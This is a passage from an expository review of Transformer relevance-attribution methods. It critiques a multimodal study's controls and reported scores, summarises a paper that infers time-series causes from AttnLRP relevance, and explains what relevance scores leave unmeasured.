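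According to the paper, this experiment used only questions about objects that were present, so every correct answer was "yes" and the model could err only by overlooking an object, not by inventing one. A change that made the model answer "yes" more often would therefore raise accuracy. More frequent "yes" answers cannot easily explain the gains on the full benchmark, which includes absent objects, but the controls did not cover it. The reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, raises another doubt, because an accuracy of 83.24% would imply an F1 of about 91% if all the objects were present, but the paper gives 83.12%.

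The paper also assumes that total relevance is nearly fixed, so LIME can only move it between tokens. With AttnLRP, the constant terms of the softmaxes absorb some relevance, and changing the keys can change how much they absorb. The image tokens' share could therefore rise partly because less relevance reaches the text. This affects how to interpret the scores more than it affects the practical result, since accuracy improved either way.

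### Reading causes from a forecasting model

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, used relevance to infer which time series cause which. They trained Transformers to forecast several series together, such as sensor readings. For each forecast, they computed the relevance of every earlier value, averaged its absolute size over many samples, and kept the highest-scoring inputs as likely causes.

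They prove that, under certain conditions, a past value is a direct cause exactly when the predicted distribution is sensitive to it. The main conditions are:

- Hidden variables create no misleading links between the target and series that do not cause it.
- No series affects another within the same time step.
- The model's time window is long enough to include every cause.
- Separate causal effects do not cancel exactly.

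The proof concerns the gradient of the true distribution, but the experiments substitute AttnLRP relevance from a trained model. The proof does not show that the two always identify the same causes.

In simulations, the method often recovered the known causes better than established techniques, especially with many variables or long delays. Attention weights gave similar results in one-layer models but revealed little about the causes in deeper ones. Results were more mixed on CausalTime, a benchmark of realistic data where a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking of possible causes. A small Transformer scored 0.87 on air quality, 0.70 on traffic and 0.72 on medical data. A simple two-layer network with the same kind of gradient analysis scored 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87, so the approach does not depend on attention.

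Performance fell as the researchers added hidden variables, which break the first condition. Passing the Transformer's graph to a causal discovery method designed for hidden variables improved the results.

Wang and colleagues also changed each input by one standard deviation and found that the effect on the forecast correlated strongly with relevance. This check supports the scores as a description of the model, but it does not test whether the inputs cause the outcome being forecast. If a model forecasts rain from a barometer reading, changing that reading will change the forecast but not the weather.

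### What a relevance score leaves open

Relevance scores divide a prediction the model has already made among the tokens, but they do not measure how the prediction would change without a given token. As the earlier examples showed, deleting one of two interchangeable tokens can change almost nothing, and a token with positive relevance can lower the output. Measuring the effect of removing a token requires removing it and running the model again.

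Relevance scores also don't measure whether the evidence is true. If a passage gives the wrong year and the model repeats it, a faithful explanation will highlight the wrong year. In translation, a high source share shows that the model relied on the source, but the model can still mistranslate a word it relied on. Similarly, in the multimodal study's sample of 100 questions, 11 answers stayed wrong under LIME even though the image tokens' share of relevance rose by an average of 0.031 in that group.
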